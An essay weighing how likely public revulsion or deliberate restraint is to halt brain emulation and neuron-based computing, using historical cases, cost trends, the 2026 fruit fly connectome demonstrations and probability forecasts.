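In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) describes two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity. One is to build a powerful machine earlier that does not destroy humanity. The other is to try to prevent anyone from building machines that might, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. She argues that the second is obvious enough to deserve serious consideration. People who want emulated humans to arrive before less trustworthy AI are proposing a version of the first.

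According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, Grace thinks people in AI have come to treat slowing down as impossible or not worth trying. In Grace's view, they see building something like a god as a reasonable project but getting people to coordinate as too hard. The notes give medical research as an example of valuable work that safety concerns slow down.

Medicine also shows how restraint can work without universal agreement. A researcher may need a hospital to supply tissue, a committee to approve the experiment and a funder to pay for it, and any of them can stop the project by refusing. If a project needs five approvals and has an 80% chance of getting each one, it goes ahead only about a third of the time. The same arithmetic makes restraint look hopeless when fifty groups could do the work, because all fifty would have to hold back. The outcome depends on how many groups could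 do the work and how many others each group needs to cooperate.

An interviewer in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* raised the worry that calls to slow down would mostly affect the most conscientious people. This worry is serious for a field as small as brain emulation, where Zanichelli and colleagues say each contributor's presence or absence can profoundly shape the field's course. If the researchers most troubled by suffering left, those who remained might take fewer precautions. This is a strong argument against individual resignations, but a weaker one against laws and funding conditions, which also apply to people who are not troubled.

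Others object that we should distrust any argument that would have stopped much of technological progress, because that progress has done people so much good. This objection is stronger against revulsion than against Grace's argument, which depends on a specific danger. Revulsion at unnatural ways of making life would also have stopped in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

### What earlier cases suggest

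IVF spread despite early critics such as Leon Kass. Couples wanted it so they could have a child, and each success produced a baby their neighbours could meet. Banning IVF because other people found it repugnant would have denied those couples something they badly wanted.

No head transplant on a living person has followed Sergio Canavero's announcement that he would attempt one. Revulsion may be part of the reason, but few patients would want an operation that left them paralysed, and no surgeon could do it without a large team. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether people would forgo a head transplant that worked.

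Kass thought most people found human cloning repugnant, but he still asked Congress to ban it, as he did not expect disgust to stop cloning without a law. People would also give up less under a cloning ban than under a ban on IVF, because IVF already gives many infertile couples a child of their own.

These cases suggest that restraint is most likely to last when few people badly need the technology, an alternative serves most of the same purpose, and the work requires a large, visible team. It is least likely to last when an identifiable patient visibly benefits.

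There are too few cases to say how often restraint succeeds, and the ones people remember are a poor sample. When researchers quietly drop an idea because it disgusts them, nobody records it, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. Restraint looks more common than it is when people assume society rejected a technology that actually failed for technical reasons or is being used in secret. Restraint that has held so far could also end later.

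### Applying the conditions to brains

Copying and living tissue differ in ways that matter here:

| | Copying an animal's brain | Copying a person's brain | Cultures and organoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would want it | Neuroscientists and drug developers | People hoping to survive death, some AI researchers | Neuroscientists, drug developers, buyers of unusual computers |
| Medical reason | Strong | Weak if a model of one region would do | Strong for studying disease, weak for computing |
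| Main substitute | Living animals | Ordinary AI for work, nothing for survival | Animals for medicine, ordinary AI for computing |
| Ease of hiding it | Easy once a map is public | Very hard to hide the scan, easier to hide the running copy | Easy for one machine, hard for thousands |
| Effect of a late ban | Files survive | Files survive | Existing cultures die within months |

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at no more than about 5,000, including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Even if all of the first group changed jobs, thousands of others would go on improving the same microscopes, tracing programs and neuron models.

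Most of those people have reasons that nobody finds revolting. Zanichelli and colleagues say that many scientists want to understand how perception, memory and decisions arise, while clinicians hope for a fast way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. Others hope for AI with a structure like ours, which might make it easier to align with human values. Someone horrified by the idea of a mind in a machine would find little to object to in a better way of tracing axons, so most of the work would be done by the time the final step looked revolting.

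The money is also hard to cut off, so voters who refused to pay could slow this work but not end it. If each of the 500 people costs an employer $200,000 a year, the whole field costs about $100 million a year, which a single rich donor could pay. Recently, the Fieldcrest Foundation funded the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute worked with Google on the latest fly map. The company Flourish has $500 million.

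Public revulsion would have more influence over research on mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will need validated emulations of small animals to justify the large investments that emulating mammalian brains requires. They also want reliable long-term funding for start-ups and for specialised research organisations outside universities. Researchers would have to justify projects of that size to their funders, and public disgust could make a government or a cautious company back out.

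High costs will probably keep researchers from copying human brains for decades, even if revulsion does not. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved roughly every five years since the first worm map, though this is a crude trend across very different animals. Imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would cost $2.6 trillion to $13 trillion today. If the trend held, that cost would take 60 to 70 years to fall to $1 billion, or about 40 years starting from the optimistic figure of $240 billion for newer methods. Advanced AI could shorten this a great deal. Without such help, many people may come to believe, mistakenly, that a taboo is protecting them rather than the cost.

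The scan is also the best stage to ban, because nobody could hide the tens of thousands of electron microscopes needed to image a human brain within a decade. Running the copy would take about a thousandth of the AI computing power expected worldwide by the end of 2026, which would be easier to hide in a large data centre. Pinheiro (2026) points out in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that once someone has measured a nervous system, others can duplicate, change, pause and restart its wiring with almost no effort. To enforce a ban introduced after the first complete human scan, regulators would have to track every copy of the file.

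A society that turned against computers made with living tissue could end their use within a year. Anyone can keep a CL1, a computer that runs on living human neurons, in a back room, but the neurons last no more than about six months. If suppliers stopped selling human cells for computing, the existing machines would soon stop working.

Demand from dying patients could make copying a person much harder to ban than its cost suggests. An emulated worker is poor value at current prices compared with a professional or an ordinary AI model, so employers would lose little from a ban. But a dying woman who believed she would wake up in the computer would be much like a patient asking for IVF, and her family could plead her case on television. If the scan and the model became good enough to give such patients hope, I would not expect strangers' disgust to outweigh their wishes for long.

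### The fly map in September 2026

After the male fruit fly's wiring map was released on 3 September 2026, anyone could use the copied nervous system without asking permission, and there were hundreds of demonstrations by the end of the month. On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, showed a version running in Minecraft, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Posts reproduced in Gizmodo (2026) date the Doom project to 6 September and the Super Mario 64 project to 7 September.

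Very little prevented people from using the map in their own projects. Pinheiro says the licence allows anyone to reuse it if they credit its makers, and that one Minecraft add-on includes the wiring as a compressed file of about 23 megabytes. Jessica Paquette, who made the Super Mario project, wrote that GPT Astra had produced all of her code. Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* reports that one related project, FlyWire Codex, was getting well over ten thousand downloads a day. Even if only one download in a thousand led to a project that most people found distasteful, there would be more than ten such projects a day.

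Most of the projects were jokes. The software developer Mark Unthank, who got a fly to parallel park after hundreds of failures, told the New York Times that the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do". The article, which Business Standard reprinted as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), also quotes Nelson Spruston, who directs the Janelia campus where scientists made the map. He had not imagined such uses but called them exciting, fun and a demonstration of the power of open science.

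Some people were uneasy about the virtual fly. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing it, and replies that the virtual brains are not conscious and that nobody has built a machine for tormenting flies. The nearest thing to torment was a training signal in an experiment by Alex Wormuth, who made the Doom project and also gave a simulated fly $100 to trade in bitcoin. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) explains that a profit activated 15 reward neurons, while a loss activated two neurons that deal with unpleasant stimuli. The loss signal might hurt the model if it could feel. Wormuth doubts that it can, but told the Times that someday "we may have something like this for the human brain".

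The technology writer Matt Webb made the most careful objection in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026). He thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but he still has a "nagging feeling of wrongness" because the map comes from an animal that was once alive, and there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. The lack of respect bothers him, and he asks what people will do with a cat's wiring, or a human baby's, if they treat a fly's as a toy.

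Webb says it would be absurd to stop the experiments when scientists have bred and killed countless millions of real flies. He would like people to start practising respect and gratitude in small ways, as he tries to do when he eats meat. He quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who hopes that in 20 years there will be no "non-ritualistic way to do stem-cell research". In a similar spirit, someone else who pitied the flies protested by running them in a simulated heaven, where Qubit reports they can fly over flowering meadows and choose from endless fruit trees.

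This is good evidence that openness and cheap programming tools can spread a copied nervous system faster than people can debate the ethics. It is weaker on revulsion, because few people believed there was a victim and a cartoon fly playing Doom is not disgusting to watch. A mouse that squealed and hid when players hurt it would be a much better test.

### What existing rules cover

Rules on animal research protect the animal before the scan, but they don't clearly apply to a software copy of it. Sandberg's principle of treating an emulated animal like the real one would cover the copy, but it is a proposal that nobody is required to follow.

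Webb notes that people who want to run the fly in Super Mario 64 must supply their own copy of the game, and finds it somewhat ironic that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome.

The law on killing provides much of the protection for people. It prevents a company from scanning a healthy volunteer's brain if the scan would kill them, but it doesn't prevent the company from scanning a donor who has already died, and it doesn't cover how the copy should be treated.

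Governments might also restrict emulation by accident. Some critics of AI want to limit how much computing anyone may use to train a neural network and how fast a network may run. The limit on running speed could apply to a detailed human emulation because it needs tens of thousands of chips, but the limit on training might not, since the emulation's makers copy most of its connections instead of training them.

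Living tissue falls under more rules because it involves donors, laboratories and sometimes animals, but the experiments can change faster than the rules. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) discusses mice that Kaganovsky and colleagues genetically modified so that much of the cortex and hippocampus would not develop. The team then transplanted human neural organoids into the empty space. Lavazza calls this a remarkable achievement, intended to help researchers study brain development and disease and develop therapies. A committee would be wrong to judge the organoids by what they could do in a dish, because in the mouse they have a blood supply, a body and the rest of a brain. Approval for work like this would need to include later checks and a point at which the researchers must stop.

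### A forecast for each route

Research on models based on MRI scans will almost certainly continue. The scan doesn't harm the volunteer, and the model is too loose a copy of the brain for many people to worry about. The most likely cause of a change would be a privacy scandal, such as a company using someone's scan to predict their behaviour without permission.

Emulation of small animals is nearly as safe from revulsion, with perhaps a 2% chance that public feeling stops it worldwide by 2036. Mouse emulation is more vulnerable because people keep mice as pets and recognise their distress. The chance that disgust causes at least one major funder to withdraw might be 15%. That chance would rise if a recording of an emulated mouse in apparent agony leaked, and fall if researchers found a new drug using an emulated mouse.

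Some jurisdiction may well ban human emulation before anyone achieves it, especially if a mouse emulation works first. But there is perhaps only a 10% chance that revulsion will be the main reason nobody has run a human emulation by 2064, the median date in Sandberg's model. Cost, unsolved neuroscience and better AI are all more likely reasons. Public attitudes would matter much more if scanning became cheap, if a well-known dying person asked to be copied, or if the first copy begged its makers to switch it off.

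Revulsion has perhaps a 5% chance of stopping work on cultures and organoids worldwide by 2036, because the work is so useful to medicine. There is a much higher chance, around 35%, that at least one large country will restrict the use of human neurons as computers, because ordinary computers can do the same jobs and existing cultures would soon die. The 35% estimate should rise sharply if an organoid's response to stimulation were as complex as a waking brain's, or if donors discovered that a company had used their cells this way without asking. It should fall if researchers used organoid computers to find treatments that they could not find any other way.

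The proposal that revulsion is most likely to stop is keeping a whole human brain working in a machine so that it can think for someone else. It has no medical purpose, it would need a surgical team and a donor, and nobody could mistake it for an ordinary computer. The chance that anyone does it openly by 2036 is probably below 1%. That is most likely to change if a patient whose body is failing asks doctors to keep their brain alive, because the same machine would then be life support.
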